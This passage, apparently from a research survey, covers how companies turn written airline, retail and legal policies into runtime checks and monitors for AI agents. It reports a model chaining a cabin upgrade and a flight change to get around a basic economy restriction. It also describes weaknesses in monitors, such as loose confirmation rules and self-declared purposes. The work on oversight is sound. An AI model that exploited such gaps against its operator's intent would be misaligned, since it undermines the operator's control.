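The limit of five passengers is enforceable, because a booking for six breaks it immediately and the monitor can refuse it. "Every complaint eventually gets an answer" is not enforceable this way, because an answer could still come however long the customer has waited. Schneider's result also rules out enforcing policies that compare one run with other possible runs. For example, the record of one conversation cannot show whether the agent would have given a different customer the same refund.

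The rule "Notify the customer within 24 hours" meets Schneider's condition, since a violation becomes definite when the 24 hours end without a notice. But a monitor cannot enforce the rule by blocking actions. Suppose the airline cancels a flight at noon on Monday, and by 11:59 a.m. on Tuesday the agent has sent no notice. The agent has not yet broken the rule, but it will at noon if it still has not sent the notice. The monitor cannot block the passage of time, and stopping the agent would only prevent it from sending the notice.

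*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2013), by David Basin and colleagues, accounts for such cases by separating the actions a monitor controls from those it only observes. A tool call is controllable if the monitor can block it. The monitor can only observe the passing of time or a customer restarting her own phone. Blocking can enforce a policy only if no action outside the monitor's control can break it.

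The airline can still make sure the notice goes out by having a scheduled program check the log after 23 hours and send a standard message if it finds no notice. It could also make notifying the customer a precondition for closing the case. A monitor can enforce that rule, but the rule has no deadline, so an agent could leave the case open for a week without notifying the customer and still comply.

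Some policy languages include duties. Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stores a policy as a graph with separate entries for obligations. Each obligation pairs an event with a response the system must carry out. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) gives the example of a registration system that must send information to the billing system once a student registers.

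FORGE's policy language has no built-in way to represent time, and Palumbo and colleagues leave time-limited duties to future work. Supporting them would make it easier for FORGE to detect a missed deadline, but blocking an action would still not send the required notice.

### Breaking a rule into seven parts

Even a rule that suits blocking usually leaves out details that a programmer needs. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes rewriting each requirement as a control tuple, a list of seven parts:

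κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩.

His example is the rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders.

| Part | In the approved-vendor rule |
|---|---|
| Actor (a) | The purchasing agent |
| Action (x) | Creating a purchase order |
| Resource (r) | The vendor's record |
| Condition (φ) | The vendor is on the approved list |
| Decision (δ) | Allow or deny |
| Evidence (ε) | A signed record of the decision |
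| Owner (o) | The purchasing department |

The original sentence doesn't include an owner or evidence, so a team filling in the table has to work out who is responsible for the rule and what an auditor will find afterwards. For other rules, the decision might be to refer the action to a person, rewrite it, or only log it.

Koch would enforce a rule while the agent runs only if the rule is precise, software can observe the relevant facts before the action, and a later review would come too late. He applies this test to five requirements for a purchasing agent. The approved-vendor rule passes easily, as does a rule that purchases above €5,000 need human approval. A requirement that supplier rankings be "fair, explainable, and contestable" does not pass, so Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

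A company could replace "fair" with a testable requirement, such as "compare at least three quotes". But an agent could meet that requirement with three quotes from overpriced vendors. The tuple also suits permissions better than duties, because when an agent fails to give a required notice, there is no action to put in the second slot. Koch presents the tuple as a design method and has not tested it on working agents.

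### One rule from the airline's policy

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) quotes the airline's current policy: "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." A separate clause lets customers change cabin, even from basic economy, if they keep the same flights and have not yet flown any of them.

The reservation system uses one tool for both kinds of change. A check that blocks every call to that tool for a basic economy ticket would therefore refuse cabin upgrades that the policy allows. A more exact check compares the flights. Let c be the proposed call and r the reservation as it stands before the call:

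deny c if cabin(r) = basic economy and flights(c) ≠ flights(r).

Suppose a customer has a basic economy ticket for Tuesday and wants to travel on Thursday.

| Call | Cabin before the call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change the flight to Thursday | Basic economy | Denied |
| Upgrade to economy, keeping Tuesday's flight | Basic economy | Allowed |
| Change the flight to Thursday | Economy | Allowed |

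Each of the last two calls complies with the text when the agent makes it, but together they give the customer the change that the check had just denied. Claude Opus 4.5 found this route in testing, and Anthropic called it legitimate in one document and a policy loophole in another.

The agent seems to have used a gap in the policy rather than violated it, because it broke none of the written rules. The airline wrote two rules but didn't say whether an agent may use one to get around the other. If basic economy is cheap because its buyers give up flexibility, the airline may be happy to sell that flexibility back for the difference in fare, but it won't want to if the goal is to stop people from booking the cheapest seat and choosing their real flight later.

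A human employee could ask a supervisor which of these the airline meant. A programmer has to choose, because the check will either allow the final call or deny it. She could deny flight changes on any ticket originally bought as basic economy, but that would also block someone who upgraded months ago and paid for a changeable ticket. If she instead checks the cabin at the start of the conversation, a customer could upgrade today and change the flight in a new conversation tomorrow. Both rules are precise, but the policy gives no basis for choosing between them.

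### Policies with more than one reasonable reading

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, studied how often such gaps affect test results. He defines a loophole as a point where a competent agent could justify more than one action from the written policy. The upgrade route is an example of what he calls compositional ambiguity, where the individual rules are clear but the policy does not specify whether an agent may apply them in sequence. Loopholes also arise when a policy does not address a situation, omits an edge case, contradicts itself or relies on a concept it never defines.

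Cao examined the τ²-bench airline and retail policies clause by clause, before looking at any agent's behaviour. He then checked runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, which attempted each task four times. He found 15 loopholes in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. The loopholes affected seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 retail tasks.

The models succeeded in 37% of runs on the seven affected tasks and 51% of runs on the other airline tasks. From Cao's figures, about 305 airline runs failed, and 53 of them (about 17%) were on affected tasks. These loopholes explain at most that share of the apparent errors, because an agent can also fail an ambiguous task for unrelated reasons.

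All 12 runs of one affected task failed. Under the policy, the agent is to offer compensation after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation. The agents read the change or cancellation as a requirement and withheld the compensation certificate, but the correct action in the answer key was to issue it.

GPT-5 was the best of the three models on unaffected tasks but lost the most on affected ones, falling from 64.5% to 32.1%, while the other two lost about five points each. Cao argues that if the affected tasks were simply harder, the strongest model should have lost the least. With only seven tasks, this evidence is suggestive, and deciding whether a competent employee could defend a reading is partly subjective.

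Two of the seven tasks depend on the upgrade route. The models succeeded in one of 12 runs on the first and six of 12 on the second. The maintainers of τ³-bench revised both tasks, allowing the route in one and refusing it in the other. They edited the simulated customers' instructions but left the policy unchanged. A team translating the policy into a machine check could therefore find support in the benchmark for either allowing the route or blocking it.

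The retail loopholes cause no trouble because the tools prevent the situations the policy leaves unclear. For example, the policy does not specify whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it. Modifying the order changes its status from "pending", so the cancellation tool rejects the cancellation. Cao suggests that loopholes matter when a policy is more complicated than its tools can enforce. Two domains are too few to separate the effect of complicated rules from that of permissive tools, but the retail example gives companies an alternative to perfect wording, which is to build the tool so that an ambiguous sequence of actions is impossible.

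### When a translation is faithful

A translation is faithful if the text and the formal policy agree in every situation the system can reach. Let R be the set of reachable states, T(s, a) the text's answer on whether action a is allowed in state s, and F(s, a) the answer from the check. The requirement is

F(s, a) = T(s, a) for every state s in R and every action a.

F lets a violation through when it allows something that T forbids, and it causes a false denial when it forbids something that T allows. The word "reachable" matters because some states arise only after other permitted actions. For example, a tester who starts every test with a new basic economy ticket would never try a flight change on a ticket that has been upgraded.

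Nobody can check this condition directly, because a computer can evaluate F but not T. If it could evaluate T, the translation would be unnecessary. Where the policy has a loophole, T has no single answer for F to match. The number of states is also practically unlimited, since a state includes everything the customer has said.

Formal verification can show that code meets a formal specification, but someone still has to write that specification from the same ambiguous text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls checking that translation an open problem. Researchers therefore look for particular kinds of disagreement between the text and the code.

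### Rules that cannot work

The easiest thing to test is whether a translated rule can function at all. Yu and colleagues built NOMOS, a compiler that turns a written policy into rules for an enforcement point. A language model reads each clause, chooses a condition from a list people prepared, and names the tools it applies to. The model does this five times, and NOMOS keeps only the rules that appear in at least three passes. Ordinary code then compares each candidate rule with the tools' descriptions.

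The shop's policy, for instance, says that the agent must authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookups that perform the authentication, so no customer could be authenticated and every tool would have stayed blocked. For the airline, the model required the customer's confirmation before read-only lookups, and it made one rule depend on authentication although the airline has no tool for authenticating customers.

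Defects of this kind appeared in 29 of the 79 candidate airline rules (37%) and 7 of the 53 candidate retail rules (13%). NOMOS repaired or rejected the defective rules and merged the duplicates, which left ten airline rules and five retail rules. When Yu and colleagues ran the compiler on a separate batch of candidates with these checks switched off, eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function. A larger commercial model produced some of the same defects, so a better translator would probably still need the checks.

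A rule can pass all of these tests and still do the opposite of what the policy requires. The phone company's policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues detected the mistake by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent had worked without the rules. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations. Replaying conversations is a good way to find rules that block everyday work, but it cannot reveal missing rules.

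### Comparing each rule with its sentence

Another approach is to generate tests from the policy. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool that translates access rules into Rego, the language of the widely used rule engine Open Policy Agent. A language model extracts the decision, person, action, resource, condition and purpose from each sentence. The tool then writes the Rego code and creates one request the policy should allow and one it should deny.

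Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy tested a tool that translates access statements into policy code. It accepted 389 of 485 statements as clear enough to translate, and 371 of those produced code that compiled. Of the compiled policies, 82.2% allowed the request they should have allowed, and 98.9% denied the one they should have denied. About 63% of the original 485 statements became policies that passed their "allow" test. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failed "allow" tests to the test generator rather than the policies.

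The 98.9% is less impressive than it looks, because the generated policies deny anything they do not expressly allow, so even a policy that allowed nothing would pass every "deny" test. A more basic weakness is that the tests come from the same extracted parts as the code. If the model misread "nurses may read prescriptions" as permission to change them, the policy and its test would both contain the mistake, and the test would pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to produce the tests separately from the code, perhaps by having a different model or a person write them.

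In Habib and colleagues' system, a language model fills in a fixed form for each source sentence, and ordinary code turns the forms into an NGAC graph. The system then translates each finished rule back into English, and a model judges whether the original sentence states it. People review any rule that this check flags.

The researchers tested this on 714 sentences from four public datasets. They graded the results without knowing which of several systems had produced each one, and judged 95.7% of the new system's results faithful, which left 31 sentences with errors. The check flagged 10.5% of the sentences (about 75), including 26 of the 31 with errors. A reviewer who corrected every error in the flagged sentences would leave five wrong.

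Tests that check only the graph's structure do much worse. In the team's earlier system, they caught only 9.2% of the errors the researchers had planted. One of these errors gave a user access to a patient's whole record when the sentence allowed access only to the patient's medical identifier.

A faithfully translated rule can still lose part of its meaning in the system that enforces it. NIST's own software for running NGAC graphs cannot check conditions, so in the rule that students may not register after registration closes, the words "after registration closes" remain only as a comment. Habib and colleagues therefore also tested a stricter version that leaves out every conditional permission, so the software denies those requests.

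Checking the airline's policy sentence by sentence would not have found the gap. The ban on changing basic economy flights and the permission to change cabin would each translate back into accurate English. The problem appears only when an agent changes the cabin first and then changes the flight.

### Comparing two translations

A company can also have two people or systems translate the same policy separately and compare the results. Yu and colleagues did this to measure how well NOMOS works. They wrote 16 airline rules and 11 retail rules by hand, and counted how many of the agent's changes to bookings and orders broke them. If they had scored the agent with the rules that NOMOS enforced, they would not have counted violations of any clause the compiler had missed.

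| Domain | Violations without NOMOS | Violations with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 changes (66.3%) | 3 of 116 changes (2.6%) |
| Retail | 188 of 611 changes (30.8%) | 40 of 582 changes (6.9%) |

The airline agent made only a third as many changes under NOMOS, which refused 226 attempts, as it did without the rules, but it did not complete fewer tasks. Its success rate on a single try was 47.6%, compared with 39.2% without the rules, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement was statistically significant when Yu and colleagues required two, three or four successes at the same task. Success on retail tasks did not change significantly. The agent was a fairly small open model. The company behind NOMOS has not released the software, so outsiders can check the rules but not the compiler.

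The hand-written rules had omissions too. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 of the changes, and its verdicts matched those of the rules about half the time, no more often than chance. They examined the transcripts of 77 disagreements and found that the model was wrong in 30. They also found two retail clauses that the hand-written rules did not cover properly, on refunds to the wrong card and on exchanging an item for itself. Correcting these omissions raised the measured retail rate under NOMOS from 3.3% to 6.9%.

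Many of the other disagreements came from the policy sentence requiring a "yes" before any change. The hand-written rules require a new "yes" for each change, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted one "yes" for a list of changes. If one "yes" can cover a list, the airline agent's violation rate without NOMOS drops from 66.3% to 36.8%, so almost half of the apparent violations depend on how one reads this sentence.

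Palumbo and colleagues translated the same requirement more loosely for FORGE. Their rule accepts a confirmation from anywhere in the customer's earlier messages and does not tie it to a particular reservation. A customer who said "yes" to an extra bag on one booking would also satisfy the confirmation check for cancelling another. They validate a translation by checking that every requirement has at least one formal rule (coverage) and that every rule is justified by text (faithfulness). The loose confirmation rule would pass a simple version of both checks, because it represents a real requirement and a sentence justifies it.

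They tested the translated policies on all airline and retail tasks in τ²-bench, using Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The figures below are averages over the three models.

| Domain | Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Success on one attempt | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline | Success on all four attempts | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail | Success on one attempt | 86.3% | 87.4% |
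| Retail | Success on all four attempts | 71.9% | 74.6% |

The airline averages combine very different results from individual models. The share of tasks GPT-5.2 completed on all four attempts rose from 34% to 62%, while Gemini's fell from 76% to 68%. Yu and colleagues cite a much larger FORGE gain, from 58% to 98%, but it covers only six selected tasks, so the complete results are a better guide to what a translated policy adds. They still measure the translation's faithfulness only indirectly, because they compare outcomes with an answer key that may reflect only one reading of the policy.

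Comparing two translations of a policy does not reveal an error that both contain. NOMOS and the hand-written rules both blocked every call to the flight-change tool for basic economy tickets. The hand-written rules therefore agreed with NOMOS on all 228 airline calls that it would have refused in the recorded conversations, including upgrades that the policy allows. Yu and colleagues found the mistake when they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review a sample of refusals against the full policy. The sample contained 15 refusals under the basic economy rule. All 15 were for calls that would have changed only the cabin, and at least four of the refusals were clearly wrong.

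When two translations differ, the cause is often a sentence that the company can rewrite. The airline could settle the confirmation and upgrade questions by stating whether one "yes" covers a list of changes and whether a basic economy ticket becomes changeable once the customer has paid for a better cabin.

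## Whether legal rules can be translated into machine checks

A company can rewrite an ambiguous sentence in its own policy, but it cannot rewrite a statute, and a court may later interpret the statute differently than the company did. The airline's agent is subject to both the airline's own rules on who may change a basic economy ticket and the law on what it may do with a passenger's personal data.

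### What law adds to the difficulty

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. A word in a legal rule has a core of clear cases and a fringe where someone has to decide whether it applies. Hart later called this open texture. A programmer could turn the rule into a list of forbidden vehicles, but a list written in 1958 would not include electric scooters.

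Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. Suppose local people want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, and a check that looks for trucks would block it, even though a rule meant to keep the park quiet and safe probably should not.

The words that decide a case may also be in another document. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, gives the example of deciding whether a Korean company was a small or medium enterprise in March 2017. The answer depends on at least five provisions, spread over a statute, a decree, the decree's annexes and the addenda to amendments. New size limits took effect in 2015, but an addendum let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A program written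 from the main text alone would wrongly reject some of them. The program would also need to check whether the addendum applied on the date in question, because the official text of the decree still includes it years after it stopped having effect.

Legal duties can also conflict. A passenger who asks the airline's agent to delete her data generally has a right to this under European data-protection law, but tax law may require the airline to keep her invoice. Data-protection law makes an exception for records a company is legally obliged to keep, so a check on deletion must also account for tax law.

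Courts can also change how a rule applies after the program is in use. Bae describes a 2008 ruling by the Korean Supreme Court that an old addendum to a tax act remained in force after the act was completely revised. In 2012 the Constitutional Court held that reading unconstitutional. Sometimes outcomes shift without a court ruling. German health insurers can stop a hospital from performing certain operations if they have "justified substantial doubts" that it will perform the minimum number. Over four years of decisions, the share of hospital sites below that threshold that still had the right to perform the operations rose from 34% to 64%. Software can check the threshold, but Bae concludes that it cannot encode the judgement about doubts.

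### A nationality law as a program

In the optimists' classic example, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a logic-based programming language. They chose the Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and, when they began in 1983, had no case law to complicate it.

Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a citizen or is settled in the country. In slightly simplified form, the program's rule is:

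x acquires citizenship on date y if x was born in the UK on y, and y is on or after the day the Act took effect, and x has a parent who qualifies on y.

The program works backwards from a question. To find out whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984, it prompts the user for Peter's date and place of birth, then for details about his father. The user can type "why" to see which rule made a question necessary, or "how" to see the steps behind the answer.

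Sergot and colleagues left vague terms such as "good character" undefined. The program can include such a term as a condition in its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". Some people's status depends on earlier legislation, for instance on whether they had a right to live in the country under the Immigration Act 1971, and the program leaves that question to the user or an expert.

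They found less imprecision than they had expected, and where the Act was ambiguous they could usually identify the intended meaning easily. That is encouraging, but some of their choices required interpretation. The Act treats an abandoned newborn as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. On a close reading, this makes the baby a citizen from birth, but the date of birth may be unknown, so the program uses the date the baby was found.

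The same provision exposed a problem with defaults. Prolog treats anything it cannot prove as false, which works well for most exceptions, because an exception that nobody can establish usually doesn't apply. But if both parents are unknown, the program cannot prove that either qualifies, so a straightforward translation would conclude that neither does and deny the baby citizenship, the opposite of the Act's intended result. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by having the program prompt the user for the answer. An agent's enforcement point that denies whatever it cannot confirm would produce the same error with any law that presumes in someone's favour.

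Writing the program also revealed a gap in the Act. If the baby's parents are later identified and neither qualifies, the original conclusion has to be withdrawn, but the Act doesn't provide for that. Sergot and colleagues demonstrated the program in January 1984 to officials who had helped draft the Act, and the two groups discussed using such programs to test a law while drafting it.

They tested the program on only a limited number of cases and stressed that applying rules to individual cases is much easier than simulating legal reasoning.

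### Catala and rules as code

Tax and benefit laws suit this approach because they consist largely of amounts, dates and exceptions. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language designed for them, in which the code sits beside the legal text it implements. Its central feature is a rule with attached exceptions:

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | condition : result⟩.

If no exception applies and the rule's condition holds, the rule gives its ordinary result. If exactly one exception applies, its result replaces the ordinary one. If two or more apply, the program reports a conflict, and a lawyer has to decide which takes priority. This lets programmers follow the layout of a statute that states an exception many pages after the general rule.

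In a small user study, participants with legal training answered questions about some Catala code, including whether they could certify that it did exactly what the law said and nothing more. They then talked to the developers for 15 minutes and answered again. Positive answers increased significantly, but participants were judging their own understanding, so the study is weak evidence that they would notice a mistranslation.

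Comparisons with official results are more convincing. According to Bae, a Catala version of French family benefits matched the government's simulator and revealed a rule missing from another system, OpenFisca. Mlang, which runs the French tax administration's income-tax code, passed all 476 usable test cases written by lawyers for 2018.

Some governments have tried to write the code along with the law, an approach known as rules as code. In 2018 New Zealand officials experimented with having policy staff, lawyers and programmers develop rules together. New South Wales published a machine-readable version of its 2020 regulation on community gaming, which covers activities such as raffles. An agent that advises people on benefits could call an official program instead of calculating the payment itself, and the agency could update the program in one place when the law changed.

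*Programming Languages and Law* (2022) argues for making some legal rules more formal, but not all, and for drafting laws more the way programmers develop software. Based on the evidence from France, this seems reasonable for calculations, but it is less clear how far it applies to rules that depend on someone's conduct.

### 52 programmers and one speed limit

In a 2013 experiment with 52 programmers, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested how easily a speed limit can be encoded. The rule looks simple, since it compares two numbers. Each programmer worked alone to write software to read a car's speed over an hour-long commute and issue mock tickets.

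Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They had two weeks, recorded data from a Toyota Prius and a list of speed limits along the route. The three groups received different instructions:

| Group | Task |
|---|---|
| Letter of the law | Issue tickets according to the exact wording |
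| Intent of the law | Issue tickets according to what the law is meant to achieve |
| Written specification | Follow detailed requirements that a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed |

Programs enforcing a speed limit issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?*. Suppose a car reports its speed once a second and spends ten minutes over the limit. A program that treats each reading as an offence would issue 600 tickets. A program that treats continuous speeding as a single offence would issue one, and a program that allows a margin of a few miles per hour might issue none.

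The law had never needed to settle this, because a police officer stops a speeding driver once. Officers also tend to overlook small excesses, for good reason. In the recorded drive, hills pushed the car over the limit even with cruise control set exactly to it. Some students who followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would.

The spread partly reflects the different instructions, and Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) attributes the variation to assumptions such as whether to follow the letter or the intent of the law. The students also had no legal training. But Bae cites an experiment in which legally trained people encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act, and their versions also diverged unless they had first agreed on the meaning of key terms.

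*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that legislators write many laws on the assumption that officials will use leniency and discretion. A program that enforces such a law perfectly therefore changes the law's effect, even if it follows every word. The paper proposes that whoever automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep human judgement in another. For instance, a camera could detect speeding while a person decides whether to issue the ticket.

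### Who chose the reading

Critics of legal code object that a program must adopt one reading of a law even when several are possible. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) argues that regulation by code is always more specific and less flexible than the law it implements, which lets developers build in their own interpretation. Publishing the code does not fully solve this. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) points out that an account of how a program works doesn't reveal why the programmer chose a particular reading, or whether she considered everyone whose interests it affects.

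One drastic option is to enact the program itself as the law, leaving nothing to interpret. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) considers this and notes that people would lose a way to challenge unjust results. At present they can argue that an official misapplied the law, but if the program were the law, they could argue only that the law itself was wrong. Precise rules can also have strange consequences. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) discusses examples from the numerical provisions of European traffic rules, and notes that legislators could have missed some of these consequences even if they had written the rules as code.

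Officials also choose between interpretations of the law, often without writing them down, so critics should compare code with actual administration rather than with an ideal court. Code can make a choice easier to find and challenge if the organisation records it. Koch's control tuple already includes an owner for each rule. For a legal rule, the record should also include the provision, the interpretations the organisation rejected and the reasons.

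Bae shows how to test a reading of a legal rule once someone has chosen it. After the Korean addendum expired in March 2018, a company over the new limits either lost its status or received a three-year grace period, depending on how one reads a single paragraph. Bae wrote a program that applied the first reading and compared its results with what listed companies had stated in their annual reports, across 10,901 company-years. The two readings gave different answers in 189 company-years, and the companies' statements matched the first reading in 130 of those, or about 69%.

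That supports the reading but does not prove it, since the companies could have misread the law themselves. The comparison gave stronger evidence about the addenda, because adding one transitional provision to the program raised its agreement with the companies' statements from 83–86% to 89–90%.

Bae also had four language models write the rules. Giving them the right provisions improved their results, but the improvement looked smaller when Bae scored them against the companies' statements than against his own program. Part of that difference follows from how he set up the comparison, but it still suggests that legal programs, like translated business rules, can score well by repeating mistakes in the answers they are scored against.

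### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that code can match its specification and still be unlawful. From 2015 the government used the scheme to look for welfare overpayments. It compared the income that recipients had reported with their tax records, and often calculated debts by spreading annual income evenly over the year.

Australian social security law based most of these payments on what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and received benefits from January to June while truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, so the system assigns her A$1,000 of income in each one. It then flags her for hiding income while on benefits and claims a debt. The division is correct, but her average income is not evidence of what she earned in any particular fortnight.

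The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the proposal ministers approved did not mention the problem. People who disputed a debt often had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove it. The scheme wrongly claimed debts from more than 400,000 people.

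Robodebt did not involve a language model, and a better model would not have fixed it, because the specification had no legal basis. The code could have passed every test described so far for comparing it with the specification and still been unlawful. A lawyer therefore has to approve the rule before anyone checks the translation, and someone has to be able to stop the project if the lawyer rejects the rule. A gap between two income figures could still have been a lawful reason to look into a case, so an agency could let an agent flag the gap but not permit it to issue a debt.

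### Separating what a log can settle from what it cannot

US researchers working on health privacy took a more cautious approach to translation. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits when hospitals and insurers may disclose patients' information. Henry DeYoung, Deepak Garg, Anupam Datta and colleagues (2010) wrote its disclosure rules in formal logic, along with those of a law on financial privacy. Under their scheme, a disclosure complies if it satisfies at least one rule that permits it and every rule that restricts it:

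(P₁ ∨ … ∨ Pₘ) ∧ (N₁ ∧ … ∧ Nₙ),

where each P is a permitting rule and each N is a restricting one.

Garg, Limin Jia and Datta followed this in 2011 with an algorithm called "reduce" for auditing records of past disclosures. It works out every condition it can settle from the log and returns a shorter formula containing only the conditions that remain.

One HIPAA rule allows a hospital to give the police information that the hospital believes in good faith is evidence of a crime on its premises. Suppose a police officer asks a hospital's AI agent for the record of a patient who was in the emergency department during an assault.

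| Condition | Source of the answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The sender is an organisation covered by HIPAA | The hospital's registration | True |
| The recipient is a law-enforcement official | A verified directory | True |
| The hospital believes in good faith that the record is evidence of a crime on its premises | A person at the hospital | Unknown |

If B stands for the last condition, the rule becomes true ∧ true ∧ B, which reduces to B. Someone such as the hospital's privacy officer then decides B, which may mean judging whether the record is evidence, or whether an assault in the car park counts as being on the premises. Once that answer is logged, the algorithm can run again and finish.

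If the request had come from a journalist, the second condition would be false, making the whole rule false whatever the hospital believed. The privacy officer would therefore not need to consider B. The algorithm would then check the other permitting rules and report a violation if none could apply.

Garg, Jia and Datta reported that their logic could express all 84 of HIPAA's disclosure-related clauses, and they tested the algorithm on simulated logs. The algorithm checks disclosures after they happen. An agent's enforcement point could run a similar calculation beforehand and hold the message until a person answers, because no one can take back a disclosed medical record. This safeguard would depend on the person's attention, but a narrow question about one patient would give her a better chance of catching a mistake than a general request to approve the message.

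This seems to be the most promising way to handle open texture, and it resembles how Sergot and colleagues treated "good character". It works only if the formalisation correctly marks which conditions need judgement. If a programmer replaced "believes in good faith" with "a police officer sent a request", the privacy officer would no longer be asked to make that judgement, and nobody would notice.

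### Purpose limitation and a passenger's phone number

Data-protection law contains many rules of this mixed kind. For example, the purpose limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and forbids it from later using the data in ways incompatible with those purposes.

Suppose the airline collects passengers' phone numbers so that it can tell them about changes to their flights. Each stored number carries a label listing its permitted purposes, and each workflow has a purpose that the airline assigned in advance. The basic check is

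allow the use if purpose(workflow) ∈ purposes(data).

| Proposed use | What a permission can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Text a passenger about a delay | The purpose matches, and the number belongs to someone on that flight | Almost nothing |
| Text her a hotel offer for her destination | Marketing is not on the label, and she has given no consent | Whether the offer is compatible with the original purpose |
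| Send numbers to a firm that studies delays | The recipient, the fields sent and whether a contract is on file | Whether the study qualifies for the rules on statistics, and whether its safeguards are adequate |

The GDPR's factors for judging the hotel offer include the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the airline collected the data, the data's sensitivity, the possible consequences for the passenger and any safeguards. The GDPR does not assign weights to these factors. Software can gather the facts for each one, but someone has to decide whether together they make the new use compatible. Even if they do, other law on electronic marketing may forbid the text.

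The purpose has to come from the workflow, because an agent that states its own purpose could label an advertisement as a service message. Even then, a check when the agent reads the data may not be enough. The agent makes the same call to look up a phone number whether it will report a delay or add the number to a marketing list. Only a later action shows the difference, so the purpose label has to stay with the number when the agent copies it into a note, a summary or another agent's instructions.

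Michael Tschantz, Datta and Jeannette Wing proposed a way to audit purpose in 2012. They say an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan to achieve that purpose, and they compare the logged actions with the plans that would make sense for it. If the airline's agent looked up 5,000 phone numbers to report a delay on a flight with 180 passengers, the method could show that not all the lookups were for that purpose. It could not detect a second purpose that required exactly the same lookups.

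The membership test also cannot determine whether the airline's stated purpose is specific enough to be lawful. If the label is "improving our services", nearly any use will match it and pass the check. This is the Robodebt problem on a smaller scale, since the fault lies in what the airline gave the software to enforce.

### Agents that interpret the law themselves

Another proposal is to have the agent interpret the law itself, much as a competent employee would, instead of translating each statute into machine checks. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should design agents to obey a broad set of laws and to refuse illegal actions even when users request them. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users but willing to break the law for them. They suggest that the law could place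 duties on agents without giving them the rights of a person.

A law-following agent could in principle deal with open texture and purpose better than a list of conditions. It could recognise that the army truck is a memorial. It would also face the same problems as any model judge, and it would need to identify the right law before interpreting it. The studies that Bae surveys suggest that this step is harder than it sounds:

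- On 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from around the time a new Civil Code took effect, nine language models showed a strong bias towards the newer law.
- Models that updated German statutes with a single amendment produced an exactly correct text only about half the time.
- A standard system for looking up French tax provisions retrieved the correct version for the date 0% of the time.

Newer models may do better, and a search tool that accounts for dates should fix much of the French problem. But these errors are about which legal text applies, so an agent that makes them can break the law even if it reasons well.

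Developers can also find the cases that need a lawyer by comparing model-written formalisations of the same rule. Bae cites a 2026 method that uses a solver to search for inputs on which several such formalisations of an EU provision give different results. A lawyer could then decide those cases instead of reviewing every rule, although the method would miss mistakes that all the formalisations share.

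Work on turning AI regulation into run-time controls has not yet tested legal accuracy. Kholkar and Ahuja cite the EU AI Act as part of their system's motivation and say the system's explanations align with AI governance frameworks. But their accuracy figures measure how well the judge applied companies' own rules, not whether a lawyer would find the system compliant with the Act.

Working from international standards on AI management, Koch concludes that compiling them directly into run-time checks would be a mistake. An organisation can satisfy such a standard while its agent has no meaningful limits, because the standard covers how people manage risk and does not define actions a machine could block. The AI Act's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system would probably need human review and audits, like the fair-ranking rule in his purchasing example. Koch's first criterion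 for evaluating a translation is faithfulness to the original requirement, but he has not measured it.

In a good test, several lawyers would first decide independently whether the same few hundred agent actions were lawful. Researchers would need to report how often the lawyers agreed before comparing the machine check with any of them. If two lawyers agree on only 80% of the cases, a check that matches one of them 95% of the time has mostly reproduced that lawyer's opinions.

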